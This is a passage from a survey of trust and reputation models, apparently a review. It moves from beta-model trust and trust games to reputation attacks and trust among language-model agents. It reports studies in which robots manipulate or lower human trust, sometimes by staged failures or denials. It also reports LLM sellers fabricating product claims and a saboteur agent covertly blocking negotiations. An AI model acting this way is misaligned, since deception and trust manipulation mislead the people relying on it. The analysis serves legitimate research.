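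Part of the explanation is that a person can trust a robot more without crossing her threshold for relying on it. Timing also matters, because the trust-aware robot reached for the glass after the person had watched several successes, while the other robot reached for it at the start. People could therefore react quite differently to the robot reaching for the glass, even if their trust rose by the same amount over the whole task. Chen and colleagues also found that a success raised trust more when it came early, which they attribute to a cognitive bias. But early successes also count for more in the beta model, so the effect need not be a bias.

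Jacovi and colleagues go further, arguing that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures nothing relevant, because they have nothing to lose. They would study trust only in tasks that are laborious enough for people to need help and where errors would do harm. This seems too strict, since someone with nothing at stake now may still have a settled readiness to rely on the system, similar to the dispositional trust that Herzig and colleagues describe. But a doctor's answer about a trivial task is weak evidence of what she would do when treating a patient.

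It is also unclear whether the hidden number in these models is trust. Chen and colleagues introduce it as a compact summary of the history between person and robot. Their model of behaviour had a log-likelihood of −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without it, where a higher figure means a better fit. The version with trust has at least three more parameters, and under Akaike's criterion, a common test, it takes a gain of about three to justify three extra parameters. On these figures, trust added little to the prediction of when people would step in. Mangalindan and colleagues have better grounds for calling the number trust, since their model's estimates correspond to the trust that people report.

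### Can a planner manipulate trust?

A robot that chooses its actions for their effect on a person's trust could be accused of manipulation. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) shows in simulation how such manipulation can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose a person follows the robot's advice 40 per cent of the time and otherwise does the opposite. If the robot's goal is for her to turn left, it should advise her to turn right, and she will turn left 60 per cent of the time. If it first lowers her trust so that she follows its advice only 20 per cent of the time, she will turn left 80 per cent of the time. A planner that assumes people behave this way will therefore act to lower their trust.

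The paper's remedy is to add a reward for gaining trust. This stops the robot from lowering trust, but gives it a reason to raise trust whether or not that trust is deserved. In the delivery study, denial was the best way to avoid losing trust, so a robot with this reward might learn to deny its failures. It would be better to reward the robot for matching trust to its real ability, which is close to what the Delft formalisation requires.

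Even then, the robot could use dishonest means. By dropping bottles on purpose, it gives an overconfident person a more accurate view of its ability to handle the wine glass. Her distrust may count as warranted under the causal definition, because if the robot were better with glasses, it would not drop the bottles and she would trust it more. The definition requires trust to depend on trustworthiness, but it does not rule out deception as the way the robot brings this about.

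One defence of a robot that fails on purpose is that it wants the same thing as the person. Chen and colleagues assume this, and also that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. Deliberate failures undermine the second assumption, because once people know that some failures are staged, they will learn less from any failure, including a real one that ought to worry them. The defence is also unavailable when interests differ. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) models a machine in traffic that uses its movements to persuade people. The method has so far been tested only in simulation. The model also keeps trust fixed, so it leaves out what happens when drivers discover that a signal misled them.

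*Adjust for Trust* recommends telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust. This suggests judging whether a method is acceptable by asking if it would still work on someone who knew about it. Reasons for and against an answer can be just as useful to a user who knows why she is getting them, but a staged failure or a false denial stops working once she recognizes it as one.

Starting with easy tasks is harder to judge, because the sellers of the fake painting on eBay did much the same. Chen and colleagues' robot differed in that it could lift the glass, but a person who had only seen it move plastic bottles could not know that. The robot would have given her better evidence by first lifting an empty glass that nobody minded losing.

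## What happens when the trusted party can adapt?

The table-clearing robot's ability to lift a wine glass did not depend on what the person thought of it, but a courier, C, that knows how its customer A computes trust can plan its conduct around the result. Suppose C's last 98 boxes all arrived on time. Under the beta model, its expected success is 0.99, and A uses C as long as this is at least 0.714. C then starts giving its vans to a richer customer, so every hospital box arrives late. After 38 late boxes in a row, C's expected success is still 99/138, or 0.717, and A stops using C only after the 39th. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, A would stop after the third late box, but two on-time deliveries of stationery would then bring C back above the threshold.

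The beta model treats a record as a sample from a fixed success rate, but a courier that chooses its conduct can build a good record and then exploit it. Hazard and Singh, in *Intertemporal Discount Factors as a Measure of Trustworthiness in Electronic Commerce*, distinguish two problems, adverse selection and moral hazard. Counting outcomes helps mainly with adverse selection, where the trustee's type is more or less fixed and the truster has to find out what it is. In moral hazard, the trustee could behave well but may lack a reason to.

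### The trust game

In the trust game, the truster first decides whether to rely on the trustee. If it does, the trustee either honours the trust or abuses it. Suppose C earns 3 by delivering A's box on time, and 5 by taking A's fee and sending the van elsewhere:

| | A's payoff | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the box | 0 | 0 |
| A relies, C honours | 2 | 3 |
| A relies, C abuses | −5 | 5 |

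If A and C deal only once, C does better by abusing A's trust. A can work this out, so A keeps the box and both get 0 instead of 2 and 3. C's past record makes no difference if C cares only about these payoffs.

Now suppose A sends a box every week until C abuses its trust, and never uses C again after that. Let δ be C's discount factor, the value to C today of one unit of profit next week. Honest deliveries are worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ), while abuse brings 5 once. Honesty pays if δ is above 0.4. In general, if honest work earns h and abuse earns d, honesty pays when

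δ > 1 − h/d.

The discount factor includes the chance that there will be a next week. A patient courier that sees only a 30 per cent chance of another order has a δ of about 0.3, so it will cheat. A could make this courier more reliable by promising it regular work. But if both know which box will be the last, C will abuse A's trust on that one, so A will not send it. The box before it then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier box, so A sends none.

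A also has to notice the abuse. At δ = 0.9, A's future business is worth 27 to C, and a single abuse gains C only 2. C therefore does better by being honest if A catches more than about 7 per cent of abuses. Inspecting C in one random week out of ten would be enough, but only if C could not tell which week that would be.

Under a rule of never forgiving, A would sooner or later drop an honest courier whose van was late by accident. In *Trusting Intelligent Machines*, Andras, Esterle and colleagues mention research on a gentler rule, in which an apology can repair trust if it is costly to whoever makes it. If C had to pay compensation of more than 2 after each late box, C would no longer profit from being late on purpose, and an accident would not end the relationship.

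### Patience as a measure of trustworthiness

Hazard and Singh propose measuring an agent's trustworthiness by its discount factor. They assume that agents are rational and fairly stable over time, and that gains and losses add up and are comparable between agents. They also require trustworthiness to be a single number that is higher for the agent that would, all else equal, accept a larger loss to keep a commitment. They prove that any such measure is equivalent to the discount factor. Keeping a commitment brings a loss now and a benefit later, so a more patient agent (one with a higher discount factor) will accept a larger loss.

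They also consider customers who talk to one another. If n buyers all drop a seller that cheats any one of them, honesty pays when

d/h − 1 < nδ/(1 − δ).

For C's payoffs and one customer, this again requires a δ above 0.4. With ten customers who share reports, the threshold falls to 0.0625, so communication between customers can make up for the seller's impatience.

A buyer who knows the seller's profits can put a lower bound on δ after receiving a good item and an upper bound after receiving a bad one. Buyers can also learn about δ from behavior unrelated to keeping promises, such as how fast a seller cuts its price to get a quick sale. Hazard and Singh count this as an advantage over models such as TRAVOS, which do not show whether a seller that reliably delivers one item would also deliver a million.

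This conclusion depends heavily on the condition "all else equal". A patient courier with slow vans will still be late. Patience can even favor fraud, since an agent that does small jobs honestly for a year to steal one large shipment is also accepting a loss now for a gain later. The proof does not cover this case, because it applies only to commitments where keeping one's word brings a loss first and a gain afterwards. The discount factor is a useful measure for competent agents whose best long-run plan is honesty, but A has to establish separately that C is one of them.

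### Building a record on cheap tasks

*Rational Trust Modeling* (Nojoumian, 2017) lists seven attacks on trust models. In an "imbalance" attack, the trustee cooperates on cheap transactions and cheats on expensive ones, as the sellers of the fake painting did on eBay. In a "lag" attack, the trustee first builds up trust and then cheats on whatever comes next.

Separate records for low-value and high-value deliveries help only once C has carried something of high value. The trust game suggests a limit that A can apply from the start, which is never to give C a box if stealing it would gain C more than its future business with A is worth. At δ = 0.9 this limit is 27. C would deliver a box if stealing it gained an extra 20, but not if stealing it gained an extra 40, however long its record of delivering stationery. But under this limit A cannot give even an honest courier a high-value first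 job unless someone provides a deposit or insurance.

### Starting again under a new name

Registering again to escape a bad record is called re-entry or whitewashing. If names are free and newcomers get the same business as everyone else, C can cheat every week under a new name and earn 5 each time instead of 3. Cheating is then more profitable than honesty at any discount factor.

A new name therefore has to be worth less than an old one. Suppose newcomers must give up an amount F before they get normal terms, for instance by working at a reduced price. If C cheats, it gains 2 now and loses F next week, so it does better by staying honest when δF is above 2. At δ = 0.9, F has to be more than about 2.22. Honest newcomers have to pay this too. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this cost and showed that names that are free but irreplaceable can avoid it, though someone then has to make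 sure that nobody gets two.

Nojoumian's remedy is to include an account's age in its trust score. An older account gains more trust than a newer one for the same good conduct and loses less for the same bad conduct. The larger gains discourage sellers from abandoning old accounts. The smaller losses seem to be a mistake, because the sellers who have waited longest lose the least trust when they carry out a lag attack.

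*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) estimates how strong the temptation to start again with a new account can be. Prost designed a system for ranking authors and simulated it on synthetic data, but has not implemented it. In the simulation, a new account starts at about the 27th percentile, and 23 per cent of honest accounts would rank higher if they started again. If newcomers started at the median, about half would. Prost therefore also makes entry harder by requiring a period of probation and existing members who stake their own reputation on the newcomer. This is hardest on people who know nobody in the system, so Prost adds other routes, such as recognition from several communities.

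### False identities and collusion

An agent with many names can praise itself in a Sybil attack. Separate agents can also collude to praise one another (ballot-stuffing) or make false complaints about a rival (bad-mouthing). Prost cites a proof that no scoring rule that treats all names alike can withstand Sybil attacks. Roughly, the attacker can copy the honest network using false names, and such a rule has to give the copy the same scores. Systems such as EigenTrust avoid this by relying on pre-trusted members, but honest agents with few links to those members will rank low.

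Limits based on human effort can help too. Reading a 7,000-word paper takes about half an hour, so a system can discount a review that arrives five minutes after the reviewer opened the paper. But an attacker with a hundred names can submit a hundred times as many reviews within these limits, so they work only if names are hard to acquire.

Prost's main proposal is to rank each account by the weakest of several signals. The idea comes from HIV treatment, where a virus that resists one drug is still vulnerable to the others. Suppose C scores 50 for its number of good reviews and 50 for how well established its reviewers are. Each batch of fake reviews raises the first score by 2 and lowers the second by 1. The average rises by half a point per batch, but the minimum falls by 1, so C has no reason to buy any.

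If C's scores were 40 and 70, ten batches would bring both to 60 and raise the minimum by 20. Prost proves that, in a linear model, if some weighting of the signals makes every form of cheating unprofitable, the gain cannot exceed the gap between an agent's highest and lowest honest scores, which is 30 here. If no such weighting exists, some mix of tricks raises every signal by more than it costs, and taking the minimum does not prevent this.

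In the simulations, the attacks changed the rank of a newcomer with one strong paper by the following numbers of percentile points, before subtracting the cost of the attack:

| Attack | Ranking by the minimum | Ranking by the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 endorsements from fake accounts | −62 | +34 |
| 100 endorsements from a ring of colluders | −62 | −12 |
| 5 machine-generated papers | +3 | −10 |
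| 50 machine-generated papers | −61 | −2 |

The minimum is much better against fake accounts, although a few generated papers still help an attacker. But it ranks honest authors less accurately, with a correlation between rank and true quality of 0.51, compared with 0.62 for the average. A geometric mean reached 0.57 and made every attack in the comparison lose rank, so the minimum may not be the best choice. Prost has yet to test either rule against attackers who look for the best mix of tricks. Honest accounts with unusual habits can also lose rank. In one scenario, 9.5 per cent of honest accounts with an atypical habit, such as fast reading, lost enough rank to require a human check, compared with 3.5 per cent of the others.

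A second simulation followed 1,500 authors, 5 per cent of whom belonged to a ring. A check that flagged the most unusual 2 per cent of accounts mostly missed the ring, which was too large to be unusual. Ring members ranked 34 points above honest authors of the same quality. After Prost added a fixed limit on how often authors could return one another's endorsements, ring members ranked 27 points below comparable honest authors.

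Bad-mouthing is harder to deal with. Prost has critics stake reputation on their criticism and settles the stake later, according to how independent readers receive the paper. But in the simulation, the stakes on 98 per cent of honest criticisms were never settled because hardly anyone else read the papers, so the rule gave honest critics almost no reward for being right.

### Partners who also compete

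Companies often depend on partners that are also their rivals. Pant and Yu (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, model trust in such relationships with two numbers between 0 and 1. T is the truster's current trust in its partner, and R is the lasting damage from the partner's past violations. In each period, the truster compares what the partner contributed with what it expected, and converts the difference into a signal s between −1 and 1. With typical parameter values, the updates are:

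- After a good signal, T rises by 0.10 × s × (1 − T) × (1 − R).
- After a bad signal, T falls by 0.30 × |s| × T × (1 + 0.5D), where D is how much the truster depends on the partner, from 0 to 1.
- After a bad signal, R also rises by 0.60 × |s| × (1 − R). In every period, 3 per cent of the existing damage fades.

Suppose T is 0.8, R is 0 and D is 0.6, and the partner contributes one unit less than expected, which gives a signal of −0.76. Trust falls to 0.56 and R rises to 0.46. If the partner then exceeds expectations by one unit in every period, trust rises by only 0.018 in the first period and takes sixteen periods to return to 0.8. This makes abusing trust and then rebuilding it much less attractive than it was under the forgetting factor, where two good deliveries made up for three bad ones. But trust takes just as long to recover when the shortfall was an accident.

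Trust affects behavior in this model too. An actor gains more from contributing if it trusts a partner that is exceeding expectations, so trust and contributions can raise each other or both stay low.

In Pant and Yu's equations, reputation damage only slows the recovery of trust, although they describe it as a ceiling. As long as R stays below 1, steady cooperation brings trust arbitrarily close to 1. Their simulations support this, with trust typically at 111 per cent of its pre-violation level after 35 periods of cooperation.

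Pant and Yu's validation is weaker than it looks. They ran 78,125 combinations of parameters and report, as a robust result, that trust typically falls three times as fast as it grows. But this figure is the ratio of two parameters they chose, such as 0.30 and 0.10. They also simulated the alliance between Renault and Nissan, which went into crisis when its leader, Carlos Ghosn, was arrested in 2018. Simulated trust fell from 1.0 to 0.15 and recovered to 0.45, and they gave the model 49 points out of 60 for matching the history. However, nobody had measured trust between the companies, and Pant and Yu set the level of cooperation in each phase by hand. Fifteen of the points were for trust rising in cooperative phases and falling in the crisis, which the equations guarantee. The simulation shows that the model can reproduce a known history, but not that it could have predicted one.

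### Reputation penalties for language-model sellers

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested whether a reputation penalty can restrain language models acting as sellers. Each seller wrote listings for real products and competed for buyers. It saw only some of a product's true features and could invent others. Even when told to be honest, the models had fabrication rates of 63 to 80 per cent under competitive pressure.

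The platform in the study cannot check the claims and sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. If r is a seller's reputation and D the share of its buyers who complain, its reputation falls by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ, about 0.075, forgives the complaints that an honest seller would receive by mistake. The factor λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty 4.6 times as severe at the highest reputation as at the lowest, because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less and so report fewer of their lies. Reputation also recovers a little in each round.

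They ran thirty simulated markets of 30 sellers with each of four models. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89 to 96 per cent under the other penalties, including one based on the beta model. The rule also did best on a combined measure of harm to buyers and honest sellers.

The penalty alone hardly changed how much the models lied. Lying fell only when a seller whose reputation had dropped also received a note suggesting that it reconsider what might have caused the drop. When the note stayed in the seller's memory, fabrication fell by about 0.6 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, by 0.17 for GPT-4.1-mini, and by 0.34 for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

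Yang and colleagues call this self-interested honesty, since sellers went on lying when there was no penalty. But they report that a note shown in every round made sellers honest even without a penalty, so the wording of the note probably explains much of the honesty. The trust game assumes that a trustee works out its best response to a penalty, and these models did not do so unaided. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones might respond to the penalty without a note. They might also be better at keeping their complaints just below τ. The models in the study failed at this when told to try, and lied far too much to escape the penalty.

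### Users, developers and regulators

Andras and colleagues point out that people often transfer their trust from individuals to institutions. A car buyer trusts the manufacturer instead of each worker, and an online shopper trusts a seller because she trusts the review system. If she learns that the review system is flawed, she may lose trust in every seller. It therefore matters whether the institution has a reason to do its job.

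One can study this with an evolutionary game, in which members of each population copy whichever strategy is earning more. Suppose there are users, developers of AI systems and regulators, with these illustrative payoffs:

- A user gains 4 by adopting a safe system, loses 6 by adopting an unsafe one, and gets 0 by refusing.
- A developer earns 5 if a user adopts its system. Making the system safe costs 2. If a regulator inspects an unsafe system that is in use, the developer pays a fine of 4.
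- A regulator has a fixed budget. Inspecting costs it 1, and pretending to inspect costs nothing.

Users do better by adopting if more than 60 per cent of systems are safe. If all users adopt, developers do better by paying for safety when more than half of regulators inspect. But regulators always do better by only pretending to inspect. Inspection therefore dies out, then safety, and finally users' trust. Users and developers each end up with a payoff of 0, although they could have had 4 and 3 respectively.

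If the government pays regulators a bonus of 5 for each unsafe system they find, inspecting is worthwhile whenever more than a fifth of systems are unsafe. The populations then tend to circle around a state in which 80 per cent of developers are safe and half of regulators inspect. In that state users gain 2 on average, so they keep adopting unless the share of safe systems swings below 60 per cent. If users lost 20 instead of 6 from an unsafe system, they would need more than 83 per cent of systems to be safe and would stop adopting. A bonus of 10 would raise the share of safe developers in the central state to 90 per cent. No bonus of this kind can make every system safe, because regulators would stop inspecting if there were no unsafe systems to find.

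Users could instead adopt a system only when they know its regulator is inspecting. Suppose also that a regulator receives 2 for each system in use instead of a fixed budget. Inspecting then earns it 1, while pretending to inspect earns 0. Developers facing inspection earn 3 with a safe system and 1 with an unsafe one, so they build safe systems and users get their 4.

This arrangement is weak because checking takes effort. While all regulators inspect, users who adopt without checking save that effort and do slightly better, so they become more common. Once they make up more than half of all users, pretending becomes worthwhile again. A newspaper or an auditor could check for everyone and publish the results, but it would also need a reason to be honest.

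## How well do trust models work for language-model agents?

The older trust models were designed with couriers, airlines and file-sharing peers in mind. Researchers now apply them to language-model agents, which fit several of the models' assumptions poorly.

A single score for each agent assumes that competence carries over from one task to another. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) ranked seven language models on three kinds of task. Kimi and MiniMax came first and second on competition mathematics, but sixth and seventh on both programming and recognising emotions in text. Their mathematics results would have been a poor reason to trust them with the other two tasks.

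Keeping a record under an agent's name also assumes that the name keeps referring to the same thing. If C's owners replaced the language model behind C overnight, A would keep adding new deliveries to the old model's record. Trust models that add up reports assume that sources make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if the sources run on the same underlying language model.

Finally, the older models start from counts of good and bad behaviour. Late boxes are easy to count, but much of what language-model agents do is free text, and someone has to decide which parts are good or bad. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, language models read transcripts of negotiations that one party was secretly sabotaging, and reported good and bad observations to the beta model. They reported far less bad behaviour by the saboteur than good behaviour by the honest parties. Honest parties ended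 up with scores of 0.75 to 0.80 and the saboteur with 0.42 to 0.51. The saboteur scored lowest, but an honest newcomer, starting at 0.5, would have scored about the same.

### Five copies of one adviser

Suppose A asks five agents whether a blood sample will survive three hours without refrigeration, and all five say yes. Each agent is right 80 per cent of the time, and A starts with even odds. If the agents' errors are independent, each yes multiplies the odds that the sample will survive by 4, so the final odds are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1.

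Now suppose the agents share a base model. On 90 per cent of questions they all repeat its answer, and on the rest they err independently. The probability that all five say yes is

- 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8⁵ = 0.753 if the sample will survive
- 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2⁵ = 0.180 if it will not.

The odds are now only 4.2 to 1, when a single agent would have given 4 to 1. The result does not depend much on the figure of 90 per cent:

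| Share of questions on which the five answer as one | Odds after five yeses | Probability that the sample survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 to 1 | 0.999 |
| 50% | 5.6 to 1 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 4.2 to 1 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |

Two agents with independent errors would give odds of 16 to 1, so A learns more from one adviser with a different base model than from four extra copies.

### Limiting the weight of copies

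MiniRep combines the answers of several agents to the same question by a weighted vote, and limits the total weight of agents that share a base model. If there are m of them and the heaviest has weight p, together they can have at most

p × [1 + 0.15(√m − 1)].

Three equal copies therefore count for at most 1.11 times as much as one, and five for at most 1.19. If we read these weights as amounts of evidence, the limit for five would be right in the blood example if the copies answered as a single agent on a little under 60 per cent of questions. But the factor of 0.15 is fixed, so the limit is the same whether copies nearly always err together or rarely do. The system also has to know which agents share a model. Zhang and colleagues assume that a registry provides this information, but an attacker with many copies would have a reason to hide it.

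They tested MiniRep with ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks of each kind. There were seven kinds of attack. In some, the attackers agreed on a wrong answer, and in others they behaved well for 30 tasks before attacking. The alternatives included a simple majority vote and four reputation systems, among them the beta model and a version of EigenTrust that had no ratings between agents to work with. Average scores, in per cent, were as follows:

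| Task | MiniRep, no attack | Best alternative | MiniRep, under attack | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.75 | 59.25 (majority) | 61.95 | 54.37 (beta) |
| Programming | 77.75 | 79.50 (majority) | 78.15 | 77.92 (EigenTrust) |
| Emotions, exact match | 21.75 | 21.50 (beta) | 21.16 | 19.59 (beta) |
| Emotions, partial credit | 34.42 | 36.42 (majority) | 33.94 | 34.87 (beta) |

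MiniRep was clearly better only in mathematics. Without attackers, none of the four reputation systems beat a simple majority vote on three of the four measures, so weighting agents by past performance helped little by itself.

MiniRep's lead of 7.5 points in mathematics without any attack could come largely from checking the current answer rather than from trust. MiniRep has a small language model, trained to recognise correct answers, check each answer before the vote. The reputation systems received the model's verdicts only after the vote, as feedback for the next task. The lead did not come from extra work by the agents, because every method received the same stored answers and the agents did not debate. The main comparison is between complete procedures, so it cannot separate the effects of the checker, the record and the limit on copies.

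MiniRep also had two advantages against the attackers. Its detector could flag at most three agents in ten, exactly the number of attackers, and Zhang and colleagues had trained it on five of the seven attacks.

### Remembering who is good at what

*Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) deals with uneven competence by weighting past results according to how similar each task was to the current one. A central language model, the truster, chooses among three peers' answers. For each peer, the memory adds up past results, counting a success as +1 and a failure as −1. It multiplies each result by the square of the similarity between the old task and the new one, and gives older results less weight.

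Suppose a peer has solved one task with a similarity of 0.9 and failed two with a similarity of 0.3. Ignoring age, its score is 0.81 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.63. The beta model would count one success and two failures and give an expected success of 0.4. With the similarity weights, A would not have to sort tasks into kinds in advance.

In one test, the memory faced six benchmarks outside the fields it was trained on, and learned after each question which peers had been right. Overall accuracy was:

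- 54.9 per cent for a peer chosen at random
- 57.5 per cent for the best single peer
- 59.1 per cent for a majority vote of all three
- 60.7 per cent for the peer with the highest score in memory
- 60.9 to 61.0 per cent for a vote weighted by those scores
- 60.8 per cent for the best peer on each part of the test, chosen with hindsight.

The fourth method picks a peer before seeing any answers and uses only that peer's answer. Its lead of about three points over the best single peer therefore comes from better routing rather than from comparing answers. It also nearly matched the choice made with hindsight, so there was little left to gain from routing whole categories of question.

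These gains depend on feedback, because updating the memory requires knowing whether each peer was right, including the peers whose answers were not used. Accuracy fell when Feng and colleagues revealed the correct answers to fewer questions. In practice, a user who asks for advice on a contract may never find out which adviser was right.

The memory also records which peers succeed and fail together. After each question, it compares each peer's result with the group's average and records which peers fell on the same side. Adding this record improved accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons, with changes ranging from −0.3 to +3.1 percentage points. But if all the peers are wrong, none differs from the average, so the memory records nothing, even though agreement is most misleading in this case.

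The central model does not use the record to discount agreement between peers, either. In the formula for choosing an answer, a favourable judgement of one peer raises the estimate for any other peer that usually succeeds when the first does. If two such peers make the same convincing mistake, the favourable judgements of them reinforce each other, although together they should count for little more than one.

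### Direct evidence and testimony

RAPS, the system presented in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), combines an agent's own experience with reports from others. Its agents solve a problem by passing messages, and each agent decides where to send its work next. Each agent keeps three beta records of every other agent: one based on its own judgments of that agent's work, one of how credible that agent's reports are, and an overall record that includes what others say.

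A "watchdog", the same language model with a different prompt, judges each piece of work as good or bad. The agent can then ask witnesses for their records. It accepts a report if it is close enough to the agent's own view or comes from a witness the agent already trusts, and adds a fraction of that witness's counts to the overall record. Under the formula as printed, the agent trusts the witnesses whose reports have deviated most often, so the inequality is presumably reversed. Muller and colleagues' objection to filters also applies here, because testing for agreement counts the same disagreement twice.

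In RAPS, an agent quickly loses the trust of other agents. Without witness reports, its expected rate of bad work starts at 0.5, rises to 0.68 after one bad message and reaches 0.77 after two. The cut-off is 0.7, so two bad messages in a row exclude it. The other agents then stop sending it work, so they may never collect the evidence that would let it back in.

Li and colleagues told some of the agents to lie and tested the system on 153 multiple-choice questions. The percentages of correct answers were:

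| Honest agents | Lying agents | RAPS | RAPS without reputation | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 88.2 | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 87.6 | 83.7 | 81.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 84.3 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 83.0 | 33.3 | 32.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 86.3 | 53.6 | 52.9 |

Reputation added only two correct answers out of 153 when there were no liars, but raised the number of correct answers from 51 to 127 when three of the five agents were liars. The rest of the system stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the reputation component works against liars.

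This is weaker evidence for keeping a record, because removing reputation also removed the watchdog's checks, which take extra computation. A version in which the watchdog checked each message but kept no record would show how much the record contributes. Reputation protected the RAPS group from its three liars, but the group scored 83.0 per cent, the same as a single honest agent that reasoned step by step.

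All the agents, including the watchdogs, used the same base model. A watchdog can often spot a deliberate lie because it can produce the right answer. If an honest agent makes a mistake that the base model tends to make, the watchdog will probably make the same mistake and rate the work as good.

### Knowing whom to trust

The negotiation study tested whether language models act on their trust. Five parties negotiate over five issues in a project, such as its budget and location. A deal needs four of the five votes, and each party has a private minimum it needs from a deal. One party secretly wants no deal. Every game has at least one deal that meets the minimums of all four honest parties, so they could always agree without the saboteur.

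The same agents play twenty games in a row, each with at most fifteen rounds, and only their trust scores carry over between games. They compute these scores using the beta model, a fixed list of criteria or their own criteria. By the fifth game, honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments in the main setting. The main analysis covered two language models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast. The beta model was never the best method for either, but it was the only method that stayed above 89 per cent throughout.

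Scores by themselves did not significantly raise the number of deals. Agents also needed instructions on how to use them in proposals and votes. The clearest results come from Grok in games with one hard bargainer, a party that holds out for more than its minimum:

| What the agents received | Games that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| No scores or instructions | 45.5% |
| Scores only | 35.5–45.0% |
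| Instructions, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
| Instructions, with random scores | 55.5% |
| Instructions, with the scores from the "scores only" games | 61.5–66.0% |
| Instructions, with scores formed under those instructions | 58.0–68.5% |

The ranges cover the three ways of computing scores. Of the experiments described here, this one best isolates the effect of trust. Agents with fixed or random scores received the same instructions, so the instructions alone cannot explain the highest rates. The fifth row separates the quality of the scores from how well agents used them. Instructions raised the rate of agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points when the scores stayed the same, but the scores that agents formed under instruction were no more useful than the old ones.

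The effect was smaller elsewhere. In games with two hard bargainers, instructions and scores raised Grok's rate from 41.5 per cent to between 50.5 and 53.5 per cent. Gemini formed the most accurate trust but gained less from it, and its gain in those games was not significant.

Many negotiations failed because an honest party overlooked the effect of its own vote. A deal can pass with one refusal but not two, so if the saboteur is sure to refuse, any honest party that also refuses blocks the deal. This happened in about 90 per cent of Gemini's failed games with trust scores and two hard bargainers, and in up to 48 per cent of Grok's. The honest party that refused had usually identified the saboteur, but recognised in only 0.8 per cent of cases that its own vote was decisive.

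Suppose a party gets 67 if there is no deal, has an offer worth 77, and hopes for one worth 92. If refusing leaves it with either the better deal or none, it should refuse only if its chance of the better deal is above 10/25, or 40 per cent. Trust scores can help it estimate that chance. But it also has to recognise that refusing will end the current offer, and it can fail to do so even with perfect trust scores.

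The study had only one saboteur at a time, and its role never changed. The model the saboteur runs on also seems to affect how often honest agents identify it. They identified a saboteur running on Gemini in 96.6 to 98.8 per cent of assessments, and one running on Grok in 89.2 to 96.0 per cent.

### Can language models reason about trust?

Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory requires a truster to distinguish inability from unwillingness. In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can apply the theory to a conversation. They gave four models a summary of the theory and invented conversations between a professor and a prospective PhD student. The models had to identify each person's goals and assess willingness, competence, safety and the level of trust. The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 3 by how well they matched Debnath's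 own.

In the fourth conversation, the student has missed a second deadline because he could not get a program to work, and he did not ask for help. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 2 all got full marks for answering that trust was now low, while Mixtral got 1. The models did worse on the reasons. Llama 3.3 scored 1 for both willingness and competence, and GPT-4o scored 1 for safety. These marks matter more because the reasons are what the theory adds to a simple score. GPT-4o's output for the first conversation also included a false detail, that the professor had asked for a clear methodology.

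This evidence is thin, as expected from a pilot. One person's answers set the standard, and a model could do well by summarising the conversation in the prompt's vocabulary. Changing one fact at a time would be more informative. For example, if the student had asked for help early and still failed, a model that understood the theory should rate his willingness higher, but not his competence.

All four models are also old. The negotiation study used newer ones, though not the strongest available in late 2026, and examined their private reasoning. Without trust scores, the models discussed the proposer's credibility in only about 2 per cent of votes. With scores, Grok judged the proposer in 91 to 99 per cent of votes and Gemini in 20 to 63 per cent. These models could evidently reason about trust, but seldom did so without being given scores.

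### When the model behind a name changes

*Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) describes how a trustee can change without its users knowing. One company's tool recommends antenna settings for a mobile network, and another company's agent acts on them. The tool receives a faulty model update and its recommendations start to drift. Its owner notices and restricts its use internally, but the other company's agent continues to rely on it.

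A long record makes this worse, because the beta model without forgetting is slow to register the change. None of the experiments above tests a real update. The closest are trials in which Feng and colleagues changed which peer was reliable. The memory helped a great deal when most of the evidence favoured the new pattern, and in the most extreme trial it raised the accuracy of the smallest central model from 46 to 71 per cent. But when the history was split evenly between the old and new patterns, the memory lowered the accuracy of four of the five central models by 2 to 4 percentage points.

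Feng and colleagues say that ambiguous evidence inevitably produces an ambiguous memory. But the central models did not treat the memory as uncertain, since they chose the same peer for 62 to 71 per cent of the questions. A measure of certainty might have led them to rely more on their own judgement of the answers.

The experiments are also short compared with a real deployment. The negotiators played twenty games, MiniRep's agents answered 100 questions per run, and the trials with altered reliability each had 2,685 questions. A courier might handle that many orders in a week, and its owners might update it several times a year.

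A could keep a separate record for each version of C and use the old record only as a weak prior for the new version. But A would have to know when C had changed. Sharma and colleagues propose a standard record of each tool's trust status, with notifications sent to other companies' systems when the status changes. A restricted tool would have to pass through a period of monitoring before it regained full trust. The scheme depends on each company reporting its own tool's faults promptly, but a company has a reason to delay if reporting a fault might lose it customers.
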